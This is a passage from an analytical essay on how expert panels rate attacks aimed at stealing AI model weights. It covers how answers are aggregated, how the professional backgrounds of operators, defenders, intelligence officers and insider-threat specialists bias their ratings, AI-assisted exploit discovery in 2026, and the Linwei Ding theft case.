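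Agreement between experts also means more when they rely on separate evidence. Suppose two experts start from even odds, look at entirely separate evidence and each conclude that an attack has a 70 percent chance of success. Together their evidence supports about 84 percent (0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²)), although their average is still 70. If both read the same report, 70 is about right. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reports that when well-calibrated experts have highly correlated views, the best combined estimate is close to a plain average, and exact copies of an expert add nothing. So a high score should count for more when an intelligence officer and a hardware engineer reach it separately than when two colleagues agree on it, but averaging treats the two cases the same.

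Conversation between experts can change how much each one influences the result, even if the panel stays the same. In an example by Fernandes, three experts forecast 1, 5 and 3, for a mean of 3. Before reporting, each replaces their forecast with the average of their own and those of the people they talk to. If the other two talk only to the expert who said 5, the reports become 3, 3 and 4, and the mean rises to 3.33. If they talk only to the expert who said 1, the mean falls to 2.67. In both cases, the expert the other two talk to gets 44 percent of the weight instead of 33. Fernandes finds that conversation doesn't bias the result on average, but makes it less precise when some people are much better connected than others. The loss of precision is smallest when everyone talks to the same number of people. A workshop dominated by one former intelligence officer may therefore give that profession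 more weight than its head count suggests.

### Adding disagreement without adding knowledge

Organizers sometimes defend a varied panel with a piece of algebra known as the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their answers

The squared error of a group's mean answer always equals the average of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the answers. Suppose four experts answer 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the true value is 3 (all invented). Their mean is 2, so its squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 4, 1, 1 and 0, which average 1.5. The variance of the answers is 0.5, and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

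More varied answers don't always reduce the error, because the two terms on the right depend on the same answers, and changing one usually changes the other. Suppose a fifth person who knows nothing about the attack guesses 5. The mean rises from 2 to 2.6 and the variance from 0.5 to 1.84, whatever the true score is. If the true score is 3, the squared error falls from 1 to 0.16, so the guess helps by luck. If it is 2, the original panel was exactly right, and the guess raises the squared error from 0 to 0.36.

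Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a more extreme example, in which the variance more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold. He considers diversity one important factor among others but objects to treating it as a substitute for ability. Greater ability, meaning a smaller average individual error, lowers the worst error the group can make, but greater variance alone does not.

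Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, studied five decades of forecasts by professional economists for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The more the economists disagreed, the larger the error of their average tended to be. The most likely explanation is that hard questions produce both disagreement and error. Forecasts a year ahead were about four times more spread out than forecasts for the current quarter, and about three times less accurate. The theorem guarantees only that the mean's squared error is no larger than the individuals' average squared error. The mean need not beat most of the individuals, and across nearly 10,000 forecasts it did so less than 70 percent of the time.

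Uninformed answers are particularly harmful at the bottom of a five-point scale. Someone who picks a number from 1 to 5 at random will average 3. If eight knowledgeable experts all correctly rate a vector 1, adding three random guessers raises the expected mean to (8 + 9) ÷ 11 = 1.55, which rounds to 2 and creates a requirement. The eight can't compensate by answering lower, because the scale stops at 1. An insider-threat specialist or a hardware engineer is worth adding if they know something about the attack that the others don't. Inviting people merely because they will say something different risks adding uninformed answers, as does encouraging everyone to rate every vector, however little they know about it.

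### Mean, median and equal group weights

The organizers also choose how to combine the answers, and the mix of experts affects each method differently. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. Equal group weighting averages the answers within each group, then averages those group averages. The panels below are invented, and each has two groups.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Equal group weights |
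|---|---|---|---|
| Seven say 1, one says 5 | 1.5, rounds to 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 26 say 1, six say 4 | 1.56, rounds to 2 | 1 | 2.5, rounds to 3 |
| Five say 1, four say 4 | 2.33, rounds to 2 | 1 | 2.5, rounds to 3 |
| Four say 1, five say 4 | 2.67, rounds to 3 | 4 | 2.5, rounds to 3 |

Every answer affects the mean, including one that is badly wrong. In the first row, a single 5 among eight answers is enough to require a countermeasure. That is a reason to prefer the median if the expert who gave the 5 is guessing or sells the countermeasure. Lorenz and Fritz, whose experiments use language models as panelists, take the mean for simple estimates and the median when the answers are skewed, with a few far from the rest.

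The second row shows the median's weakness. Suppose the six who say 4 are right because they are former intelligence officers who know of successful operations that never became public, while the other 26 have seen no such cases and reasonably say 1. The median is 1, and it would still be 1 if the six said 5, or if 15 of the 32 were such officers. A group that gives less than half of the answers may have no effect on the median, however good its evidence. The six do raise the mean, in this example enough to cross the threshold. With only two such officers among the 32, the mean would be 1.19 and would also miss the attack.

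Small changes in a panel's makeup usually have little effect on the median, but when the panel is split about evenly between low and high scores, replacing one expert can move the median from one group's score to the other's. In the fourth row, an expert who says 4 replaces one in the third row who says 1, which raises the mean by a third of a point and the median by three points.

Equal group weights give the same result in the last two rows because the number of people in each group doesn't matter as long as the groups' averages stay the same. This keeps the score from changing just because, for example, AI company staff were easier to recruit than former spies. But equal group weights can also give a few people a great deal of influence. In the first row, one person has half the weight. In the 2024 panel, with six equal groups, each of the two insider-threat specialists would have counted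 four times as much as each member of the largest group. If one of these specialists had misread a question and answered 5 instead of 2, the panel's mean would have moved by 0.25, compared with 0.09 if everyone had counted equally.

Giving each profession equal weight makes the whole panel's score a little less precise. With groups the size of RAND's, the 32 experts would be about as informative as 26, assuming they all vary by the same amount and independently of each other. That loss is worth accepting if the professions really see different things, but equal weighting has no benefit if they don't. Researchers can also weight experts by how well they answer test questions, if they can find suitable ones.

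### Which group is right

Arithmetic can show how much the mix of experts changes a score, but not whether the change makes the score more accurate. If two specialists say 5 and 30 others say 2, the score is 2.19 with one weighting and 2.5 with another. The same scores could arise because the specialists know about successful recruitments that the others have never heard of, or because they have spent their careers on cases where someone took the bribe and have seldom heard about employees who refused.

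The surgeons on the aneurysm panel present the same difficulty. They presumably understood the operation better than the other physicians did, but they also earned their living from it. A one-point gap could reflect their better knowledge, their self-interest or both.

Both groups may be right if they are answering different questions, as when one rates OC3 with an insider in mind and the other with an outside gang in mind. Lorenz and Fritz found a similar misunderstanding in their language-model panels. When asked about the size of ransom payments, most of the simulated experts started from the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim paid nothing, instead of the average when a victim did pay. Their estimates were far below the human experts'. After the researchers reworded the question, one model's estimates were within 6 percent of the human median. Reweighting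 the original answers would have changed the average without correcting the mistake.

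## Offensive operators and defenders

No published study appears to have asked offensive operators and defenders the same likelihood question and compared their answers. Researchers have mostly studied each group separately, and some of their findings fit poorly with the common expectation that operators will rate attacks as easier because they remember getting in, while defenders remember keeping people out.

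A few studies came close. A Swedish team sent one survey to the attackers and defenders in a cyber defense exercise, but apparently only defenders filled it in. *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming* (2018) took both the costs of attacks and their chances of success from the attacking team. For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 hackers and software testers and concluded that the two groups look for flaws in similar ways but get different results, largely because their experience has taught them different things about security. Those testers check software before release, so they aren't defenders in the sense used here, and the interviews covered how people find flaws, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

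### What operators have seen

Most of an operator's evidence comes from break-ins that worked. Those break-ins are good evidence that an attack is possible, which other experts may not know. RAND warned that even some senior security experts are unaware of certain attacks, and the tools for these can be inexpensive. Its example is a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, which it says is easier than many security experts realize. The cable would use less than a fifth of an amateur's $1,000 budget, so an expert who has never heard of it could misjudge even OC1. RAND doesn't report which professions the unaware experts came from, so its warning isn't evidence that defenders in particular underrate attacks.

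Operators also know how small weaknesses combine. Suppose an engineer has left an old password in a shared script, the password still works on a test server, and the test server can read a backup of the weights. A defender who reviews these problems one at a time might call each one minor, while an operator would see that together they give access to the weights. RAND scores each vector in isolation and acknowledges that its scores don't capture an attacker's skill at combining vectors.

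The same experience can mislead, because an attack that needs several steps is less likely to succeed than any one of them. If each of four steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, all four will succeed only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). An operator who remembers every step as easy may remember the whole operation as easier than it was. Failures also leave a weaker impression. A tester who tries 40 ways into a company and succeeds with two will write mainly about those two, but a panel rating each vector separately needs to know about the other 38.

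Some operators may judge attacks by their own skill, but RAND asks about a class of attacker. To rate an attack for OC1, a gifted operator has to imagine being much less skilled and having only a few days.

### Hired testers and state operators

Hired testers work with the target's permission, within an agreed scope, usually for a few weeks. Because permission removes the risk of prison, they will try things that a criminal might not. But they are also limited in scope and time, while a real attacker can go wherever the system allows and come back next year. A tester's record can therefore make attacks look either easier or harder than they are.

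Research exercises have similar limits. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated company network of about 40 machines in which skilled attackers worked for two eight-hour days. The organizers declared parts of the network off limits and automatically logged anyone who entered them.

A hired test is also small compared with a state's operation. Two testers working for three weeks provide six person-weeks of effort, which is closest to RAND's OC2. An OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, takes about 5,200. The testers know from experience what an OC2 attacker can do to an ordinary company, but to judge OC4 they must extrapolate to an effort nearly 900 times as large, with tools and infrastructure they have probably never used.

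State operators have worked at that scale, but their experience can be narrow in other ways. An operator who received a finished exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) from another unit may not know how many versions failed before it. They may have targeted foreign ministries or armies, whereas RAND asks about an average technology company. Secrecy also limits what they can tell a panel, and those who left government years ago know older tools.

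### How attackers choose

Professional red teamers, who are hired to imitate real attackers, don't always pick the attack most likely to work. In *Discovering Cognitive Biases in Cyber Attackers’ Network Exploitation Activities*, Aggarwal, Venkatesan and colleagues had them steal files from a simulated network with three levels. To reach the last level, they tended to prefer a ready-made script that was easy to run but unlikely to work over a reliable tool that took effort to set up. They also favored recently discovered vulnerabilities, which made up 50 percent of those available but 67 percent of those they exploited.

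In *Exploratory Analysis of Decision-Making Biases of Professional Red Teamers*, Gutzwiller, Rheem and colleagues analyzed data from an earlier two-day experiment. They found signs of confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. They also found framing effects, in which the way information is presented affects how people respond to it. The analysis was exploratory, and *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) notes that research on attackers' biases is still young.

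A larger experiment tried to provoke such biases. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 61 skilled participants to steal data from a simulated business. The researchers planted cues, such as decoy files and fake administrator accounts, for some of them. Those participants didn't get as far into the network as the others (p = 0.0495) and directed a smaller share of their commands at machines on the real attack path (p = 0.003). The first result barely meets the usual 0.05 standard for statistical significance. The groups also took part in different months, so something other than the cues may have contributed.

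These experiments measured how people attack, so any effect on how they rate attacks is a guess. The guess is reasonable because people learn from what they try. A red teamer who keeps using quick scripts and new flaws will know a lot about both, but have less experience to draw on when rating a slow, reliable attack.

### What defenders have seen

Defenders see alerts, incidents and the state of their own controls. Their knowledge of controls may be their biggest advantage on a panel, because RAND's hypothetical victim is an average technology company and defenders know how such companies work inside, including the servers missing from the inventory and the alarms that everyone has learned to ignore. Offensive operators see only the weaknesses along the route they take in an attack.

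Defenders' records omit the attackers nobody caught, who differ from those who were caught. Suppose a company suffers 20 noisy intrusions and 20 quiet ones, and its defenders detect 90 percent of the noisy ones and 10 percent of the quiet ones. Their files will hold 18 noisy cases and two quiet ones, so quiet intrusions will appear to be a tenth of the total when they were actually half. The most capable states are presumably among the quietest attackers, so defenders' experience is probably least reliable for OC4 and OC5.

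Defenders don't always rate attacks too low, and two defenders with different jobs could give very different scores for the same vector. An analyst who watches a company's alerts sees thousands of attempts, most of which fail, while an incident responder gets a call only after something has gone wrong and so sees mostly successes.

Two serious flaws in PHP show how much the number of attempted attacks can differ from the number of successful ones. PHP is a programming language that runs up to 70 percent of the world's websites, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug affecting 70% of the world's websites* (2026). *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws in October 2026, before PHP had released its fixes. In the second week, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria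 wrote that attacks had succeeded against decoy servers but that he had seen no evidence of real breaches. Defenders alarmed by the number of attempts would have looked for a more urgent response than those who counted only known breaches, who might have relaxed too early.

Exercises fill some gaps in defenders' experience, but the attacks in them aren't always realistic. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes one in which professional attackers followed a fixed script so that every defending team would face the same load. But a real attacker would concentrate on the weakest team.

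### Fifteen forecasts and a real exercise

The Swedish survey is the closest thing to a test of such ratings against real attacks. For *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks* (2011), Holm, Sommestad and colleagues handed it out before Baltic Cyber Shield, an international exercise with 16 attackers and six defending teams of six to ten people. At least 52 people received the survey, and fifteen completed it. The researchers write that members of all teams "except one blue team and the red team" answered. The red team were the attackers, so the fifteen were apparently all defenders.

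The respondents had to imagine carrying out an attack themselves, by making a machine in a defending team's network run their commands from a distance. They already had a working exploit and could connect to the machine. The researchers varied whether the attacker also had a user's access to the service, how severe the flaw was, and whether the machine had non-executable memory, a protection meant to stop code that an attacker has injected into memory from running. These are the average estimates of the chance of success, with standard deviations in percentage points:

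| Access and severity of flaw | Protection on | Protection off | Standard deviations (on, off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access, high severity | 85.6% | 81.2% | 8.3, 14.5 |
| User access, medium severity | 74.6% | 65.7% | 11.5, 14.3 |
| No user access, high severity | 54.7% | 52.3% | 25.4, 30.2 |
| No user access, medium severity | 42.9% | 43.7% | 21.7, 28.5 |

User access had the largest effect on the respondents' estimates, adding about 28 points on average. In three of the four rows, they gave the attacker slightly better odds with the protection on, though it should lower them. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, and Holm and colleagues suggest that the protection does little without other protections that the exercise network lacked.

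The respondents disagreed much more about attackers without user access. The standard deviation of those estimates was 22 to 30 points, more than the width of one score on RAND's 2024 scale. Yet average confidence stayed between 3.1 and 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 in all eight scenarios, so these experts' confidence ratings could not have been used to identify which estimates were contentious.

The researchers then compared the estimates with the attacks that took place during the exercise. *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (2012) concludes that experts give "fairly inaccurate advice" on questions this general, although weighting the answers by expertise would probably help. The respondents had better conditions than RAND's panel because they knew the network and had to consider only one kind of attack. Still, this was one exercise with 15 respondents, whose self-rated expertise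 ranged from none to very high. If all 15 were defenders, the comparison can't show whether operators would have done better.

### Most exploits fail, but attackers may still get in

In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts* (2017), the same Swedish researchers, Holm and Sommestad, also measured how often ready-made exploits work. They used an automated scan to choose exploits for 204 vulnerable machines in a test network. Eight of the 1,223 attempts (0.7 percent) succeeded, all with the same exploit. The researchers concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who couldn't adapt their tools.

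*A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation* (Holm and Rodhe, 2020), a follow-up, covered more kinds of attack, including malicious files and web pages. Of 5,839 attempts in a network of 1,179 machines, 185 succeeded, or 3.2 percent. Success varied widely between exploits. One for an old Windows flaw worked in 40 of 53 attempts, while 157 of the 194 exploits never worked. The researchers changed only the settings they had to and left less obvious ones at their defaults. One exploit had 52 settings, and a skilled attacker would know which to change or would pick a more reliable exploit.

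These figures don't refute the much higher estimates in the 2011 survey, because its respondents were asked to imagine a person carrying out the attack, who could presumably adjust the exploit to the target. But they show how an operator and a defender could draw opposite lessons from the same events. If an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 3.2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 80 percent. The operator would probably remember a successful operation, while the defender's logs would typically show 48 or 49 failures.

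RAND's score describes a whole operation, so the operator's way of counting fits the question better. But the 80 percent is probably too high, because attempts on similar machines tend to succeed or fail together, and somebody may notice the first 20 attempts.

### How AI-assisted hacking dates experience

Experts' experience also goes out of date. *cysemol manual v2.2 changelog* (2014), a guide to a security modeling tool, cautions that estimates from experts such as penetration testers are valid only for the time when the experts made them. In 2026, AI models shortened the period for which such estimates stay valid.

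The October flaws in PHP are a good example. The security firm Calif found the first one in August, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in an audit that OpenAI funded. Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently some weeks later, using Google and OpenAI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif used only generally available models and thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. In Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026), one of its researchers recalls a related PHP flaw from 2004, whose discoverer thought an exploit would be too dangerous to publish. Knowledge from 22 years ago was still a good guide to where to look, although an operator's sense of how long the search would take is probably much more out of date.

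In May 2026, Ryan A.'s *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* described another flaw that Calif had found by pairing AI models with human experts. The same month, Google researchers reported a criminal exploit, likely built with AI, for a previously unknown flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). In July, Adam Kues of Searchlight Cyber used an OpenAI model, available on paid plans, to build an exploit for WordPress, the website software. He said the attack works on a standard installation without any preconditions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*.

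RAND gives an OC2 attacker a score of 2 for finding and exploiting a single unknown flaw, and the 2026 cases suggest that this may now be too low. Raising it wouldn't change any requirement, because the countermeasures already start at SL2. Raising the OC1 score from 1 to 2 would make the countermeasures start at SL1, but the people in these cases were mostly professionals, not amateurs.

Amateurs' attempts to exploit the PHP flaws offer some evidence on that. About ten hours after the news broke, Taylor (2026) wrote in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* that thousands of supposed exploits were online and that none worked against an ordinary PHP server. He blamed people who had believed an AI model's reports of success. In the second week, Sanabria still thought that the public exploits didn't work, though Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, apparently had ones that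 did. AI therefore seems to have helped experts more than novices with these two flaws. But the flaws were unusually hard to exploit, and that could change quickly with an easier flaw or a newer model.

Defenders' experience is also becoming outdated. Some were used to having time between a fix and the first attacks, but in October the attempts began before the fixes came out. Defenders can also use the models to find flaws before attackers do, as Calif and Wiz did, so those relying on older experience may overestimate the difficulty of some attacks and underestimate that of others. Even RAND's newer study may need updating, since its workshop took place about a year before the earliest of these cases.

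### Two attacks, seen from both sides

Operators should be expected to rate only some attacks as easier than defenders do. Both groups have good reason to give a high score to exploiting a software flaw that already has a patch, which RAND's panel scored 3 for OC1 and 4 for OC2. Operators have often found a forgotten machine that nobody had updated, and defenders know how far behind they are with their updates. The 15 survey respondents gave average estimates of 43 to 86 percent for a similar attack, which would be scores of 3 to 5 on RAND's scale. They had to assume a working exploit and a connection to the machine, but defenders who habitually played down attacks would probably have given lower estimates.

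The response to the PHP flaws doesn't fit the simple expectation either. Constantin reports that the EU's and Britain's cyber agencies, whose job is defense, advised organizations to take systems offline, while Taylor thought the flaws were hard to exploit. The agencies may have agreed with him and still preferred to be safe, so their advice doesn't show how feasible they thought an attack was. For digital attacks of this kind, there is little reason to expect a large gap between offensive operators and defenders.

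A gap seems more likely for a physical attack, such as leaving the $180 cable on someone's desk. Suppose a hired tester who does this regularly believes that 80 percent of offices would let a stranger reach a desk, and that in 80 percent of those someone would use the cable. The product is 64 percent, a score of 4. RAND's definition also includes the attacker's willingness, which testers have little chance to learn about because they have the client's permission. If only 30 percent of real attackers in the class would risk arrest, the estimate falls to 19 percent, a score of 1.

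A defender might also answer 1, but for a worse reason. In ten years of investigating digital intrusions, they may never have found a planted cable, either because attackers seldom use them or because nobody checks for them. If the invented figures above were right, the defender would score better than the tester, even though the tester knows far more about the attack.

State operators' knowledge of physical entry depends on the work they did. Those who worked remotely may know as little about getting into an office as the defender in this example. Those who entered buildings abroad know how to do it and what would happen if they were caught, and their knowledge overlaps with that of intelligence officers. The 2026 panel's split over physical security was between people with intelligence backgrounds and people with conventional cybersecurity backgrounds, so adding more hired testers might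 not have represented the intelligence side any better.

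## Intelligence officers and insider-threat specialists

The clearest split between professions in either RAND study concerned physical security. In the 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some experts with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures were necessary or worth their cost, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. The measures included soundproofing, defenses against side-channel attacks, and separate facilities with emanation shielding, which stops equipment's electromagnetic signals from leaving the building.

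The two groups disagreed about measures, but this doesn't show whether they rated the attacks differently or which group was right. The researchers don't report how many people took each side or how either group scored the attacks that shielding prevents.

Two experts can agree about every attack and still disagree about shielding because they have different companies in mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state has three independent ways to learn an insight: hacking a laptop, which works 80 percent of the time, recruiting an employee (50 percent) and picking up emanations (20 percent). Trying all three succeeds 92 percent of the time. Perfect shielding lowers that only to 90 percent, so an expert thinking of an ordinary company would call it a waste of money. If the developer has already cut the first two figures to 5 percent each, the state succeeds 28 percent of the time without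 shielding and 10 percent with it. An expert thinking of this developer could reasonably call shielding essential.

The cybersecurity experts may have been thinking of companies as they are today, and the intelligence experts of a developer that had already fixed its easier problems. The finished framework fits both views, since it includes radio-frequency shielding and acoustically isolated rooms only from the fourth of its five levels up. In the study's other main dispute, over measures that hurt productivity, the experts stressed different concerns but mostly didn't deny either the need for security or the lost productivity. If the dispute over physical security was similar, it was partly about how much protection an insight is worth, which more knowledge of spying wouldn't settle.

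### Operations that never became public

National security experts told RAND that most of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public, so most other experts can't consult that evidence. Older operations that have since become public suggest what it might contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a wooden plaque of the US Great Seal that the Soviet Union gave to the American embassy in Moscow in 1945. It hid a listening device that needed no power supply because the Soviets could energize it by radio from outside. US intelligence found it in 1952. Until then, an expert who relied on public cases would have had little reason to suspect a plaque, even though a Soviet officer who knew of the operation would have considered the method proven.

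Some of the science is now public. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, such as a chip bag, vibrating with the sound. A cybersecurity expert who has never held a security clearance can therefore know that this kind of eavesdropping is possible. An intelligence officer might also know whether any intelligence service uses it and how often it works outside a laboratory.

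Other panelists can't easily check what an officer tells them. The officer may be allowed to say that a method works but not where, when or at what cost, so the others can't tell whether it works routinely or worked once under ideal conditions. For a few advanced attack vectors, RAND relied on testimony from several experts that the vectors had been used in undisclosed real-world cases. Asking several experts is a sensible precaution, but two officers from the same service may be remembering the same operation, and secrecy could prevent them from finding out.

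Officers may also hear more about successes than failures, because other offices read the intelligence a successful operation produces, while a failed one may be known only to the people who ran it. Offensive operators have a similar problem in that they remember the break-ins that worked, but they at least took part in the ones that failed.

### What a service can do and what it would do

A feasibility score also includes the attacker's willingness, and an officer who knows what a service can do may not know what it would do. Under RAND's instructions, experts assume the attacker wants to steal the weights and judge whether it would use a particular method "when necessary". The imagined victim is an average technology company, against which a state may never need to pick up emanations because stealing a password is easier. An officer would probably give a higher score if they imagined a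 hardened target instead, or if they took "when necessary" to mean that everything else has failed.

The operations that intelligence officers remember may have had very different targets from AI developers. The plaque hung in an embassy, and in 2004 Australian agents posing as aid workers bugged East Timor's cabinet room. Both were government targets, but the Australians wanted an advantage in treaty negotiations over oil, with billions of dollars in revenue at stake, so services do sometimes take physical risks for economic gain.

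Whether a service would make the same effort against an AI developer depends partly on what else it wants. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Many of these presumably targeted foreign ministries, armies and weapons programs. An officer who retired before AI became a priority could easily misjudge where a developer would rank among a service's targets today. The score leaves this ranking out because it assumes the operation is already under way, but a developer choosing a security level has to consider it.

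Officers also have a reason to err on the side of warning. Missing a real attack can end a career, while people may soon forget a warning about an attack that never came. If someone considers a missed warning k times as bad as a false one, it makes sense to warn whenever the chance of an attack is above

1 ÷ (1 + k)

The threshold is 50 percent when the two mistakes are equally bad and 10 percent when a missed warning is nine times as bad.

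This could have mattered for the 2026 study, whose experts apparently had to choose between "feasible" and "not feasible". Suppose an officer and a defender both put an attack's chance of success at 30 percent. If the officer votes "feasible" above 10 percent and the defender only above 50, they give opposite answers even though they agree on the probability. On the 2024 scale, both would give a score of 2. Nobody seems to have tested whether officers on security panels use a lower threshold.

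### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

The best available test of intelligence professionals' judgment is their record of forecasting political and military events. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports. For a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they extracted 3,622 forecasts. Of these, 2,013 (56 percent) used words for likelihood, such as "likely", that the researchers could convert into a probability.

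Those 2,013 forecasts were very well calibrated, meaning events given a 70 percent chance, for example, happened about 70 percent of the time. The analysts also distinguished very well between events that would happen and events that wouldn't. The researchers found no evidence that the analysts had done well mainly because their topics were easy.

The analysts' main error was underconfidence, with probabilities somewhat too close to 50 percent. This counts against the suspicion that intelligence professionals habitually exaggerate, but underconfidence could still add as many security requirements as exaggeration could. Suppose an expert gives a 25 percent chance of success to attacks that succeed 10 percent of the time, and 75 percent to attacks that succeed 90 percent of the time. On RAND's 2024 scale, the first error raises a score from 1 to 2, which adds countermeasures at that level,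 while the second lowers a score from 5 to 4, which leaves the countermeasures unchanged.

Researchers still disagree about how accurate intelligence reports are compared with other methods. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared US intelligence reports with a prediction market, where participants bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. The reports didn't state usable probabilities, so readers estimated the ones they implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* objects that these estimates were strongly correlated with the readers' own opinions, so the study may not have measured the reports' accuracy at all. The readers' personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, and marginally more accurate once they had read the reports. RAND faced a similar problem in 2024 when it turned experts' remarks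 into scores, because a comment such as "a serious service could manage that" has no obvious place on a five-point scale.

These results apply only partly to attack ratings. In the Canadian magazine Policy Options, Mandel cites a forecast he and Barnes studied that gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. After six months, the analyst could see whether the forecast had been right. A panelist who rates a side-channel attack may never find out whether the rating was right, and so has much less chance to learn from mistakes.

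The studies also measured analysts, who write reports about what governments will do. An officer who recruits agents or plants microphones has a different job, although a panel might list both under "intelligence". The results are good evidence that some intelligence professionals can estimate the probability of uncertain events sensibly, but only weak evidence that any of them can do so for attacks on an AI developer.

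Forecasting skill also depends on more than professional knowledge. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) reports on a tournament in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. The people who forecast well tended to keep doing so. Accuracy was linked to political knowledge, cognitive ability, open-mindedness, training in probability and work in teams that shared information. Two former officers with the same career could therefore differ a lot in how well they estimate probabilities.

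### What insider-threat specialists work from

Insider-threat specialists work largely from the files of people who were caught. A good file covers the person's motives, what they took, how they took it and what their colleagues noticed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' cases of bribery and cooperation include the US government employees Ana Montes, whom a foreign service recruited because of her political views, and Robert Hanssen, who spied for money. A specialist who knows dozens of such cases can describe how a theft is likely to unfold, which a network engineer usually can't.

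The files are much less useful for judging how often theft happens, because they seldom include a count of the employees who behaved the same way but stole nothing. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, five of whom are thieves, and three of the thieves copied documents to a private account before leaving. In the case files, 60 percent of thieves did this, so it looks like a strong warning sign. But if 2 percent of the honest employees did it too, perhaps out of carelessness, that adds about 200 people, and only about 1.5 percent of those who copied documents were thieves.

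To score bribery, a panel would also need to know how many people refuse. Suppose each employee whom a foreign service approaches accepts with probability a, reports the approach with probability r, and otherwise says no and keeps quiet. If the service keeps approaching people until someone accepts or someone reports it, its chance of success is

a ÷ (a + r)

If 2 percent accept and 20 percent report, the service succeeds 9 percent of the time, a score of 1. If only 1 percent report and the acceptance rate stays the same, it succeeds 67 percent of the time, a score of 4. These figures are invented, but they show that a specialist who knows exactly how many people accept bribes could still be three points off.

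Officers who have recruited agents know something about refusals that the case files don't contain, so it makes sense to ask both intelligence officers and insider-threat specialists about bribery. But an officer who spent a career approaching diplomats may not know how a machine-learning engineer would react. The files also leave out insiders whom nobody caught, who may have been more careful or had better help.

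Some leaks will never appear in the files because the employee meant no harm. Participants in the workshop for the 2026 study worried about employees who give away insights in casual conversation or at conferences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe elicitation, in which someone draws out a secret through seemingly innocent questions. The employee may never realize what happened, so there may be nothing to investigate.

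The psychologist Frank Greitzer and his colleagues have asked experts to judge how worrying various warning signs are in an employee. These judgments can help a company decide whose behavior to look at more closely, but they don't estimate how likely a given attacker is to succeed. Even if the experts agreed closely, a panel would still have to score for itself how likely bribery is to work.

### The Linwei Ding case

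Linwei Ding's theft from Google is a useful test because specialists from different professions could interpret the same evidence differently. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (US Department of Justice, 2026) gives the prosecution's account. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. During that period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He hid both ties from Google. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

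An insider-threat specialist would recognize the undisclosed second job, the personal ambition, and the copying shortly before a resignation. An intelligence officer might pay more attention to Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China reach an international level of computing power. The officer might conclude that this was state espionage, as prosecutors argued and the jury agreed.

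The judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction for trade-secret theft, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The sanctions show that the government still takes the case seriously, but they aren't evidence that China directed the theft.

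Ding's case supports a high score for OC3, the class that includes an employee acting alone with legitimate access. It also supports high scores for OC4 and OC5, because RAND defines each class as having all the capacities of the classes below it. But it is not evidence of how well a state can recruit employees, because nobody is known to have recruited Ding. An expert who remembers the case as Chinese espionage might wrongly use it to support a high score for bribery by a state.

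The case is strong evidence that an insider doesn't need much skill. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but the uploads went on for almost a year at one of the world's largest technology companies. It is less clear whether the theft did any damage. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Even if that is true, the theft would probably count as a success under the 2026 study's definition, which covers taking insights out of a company without authorization as well as passing them on.

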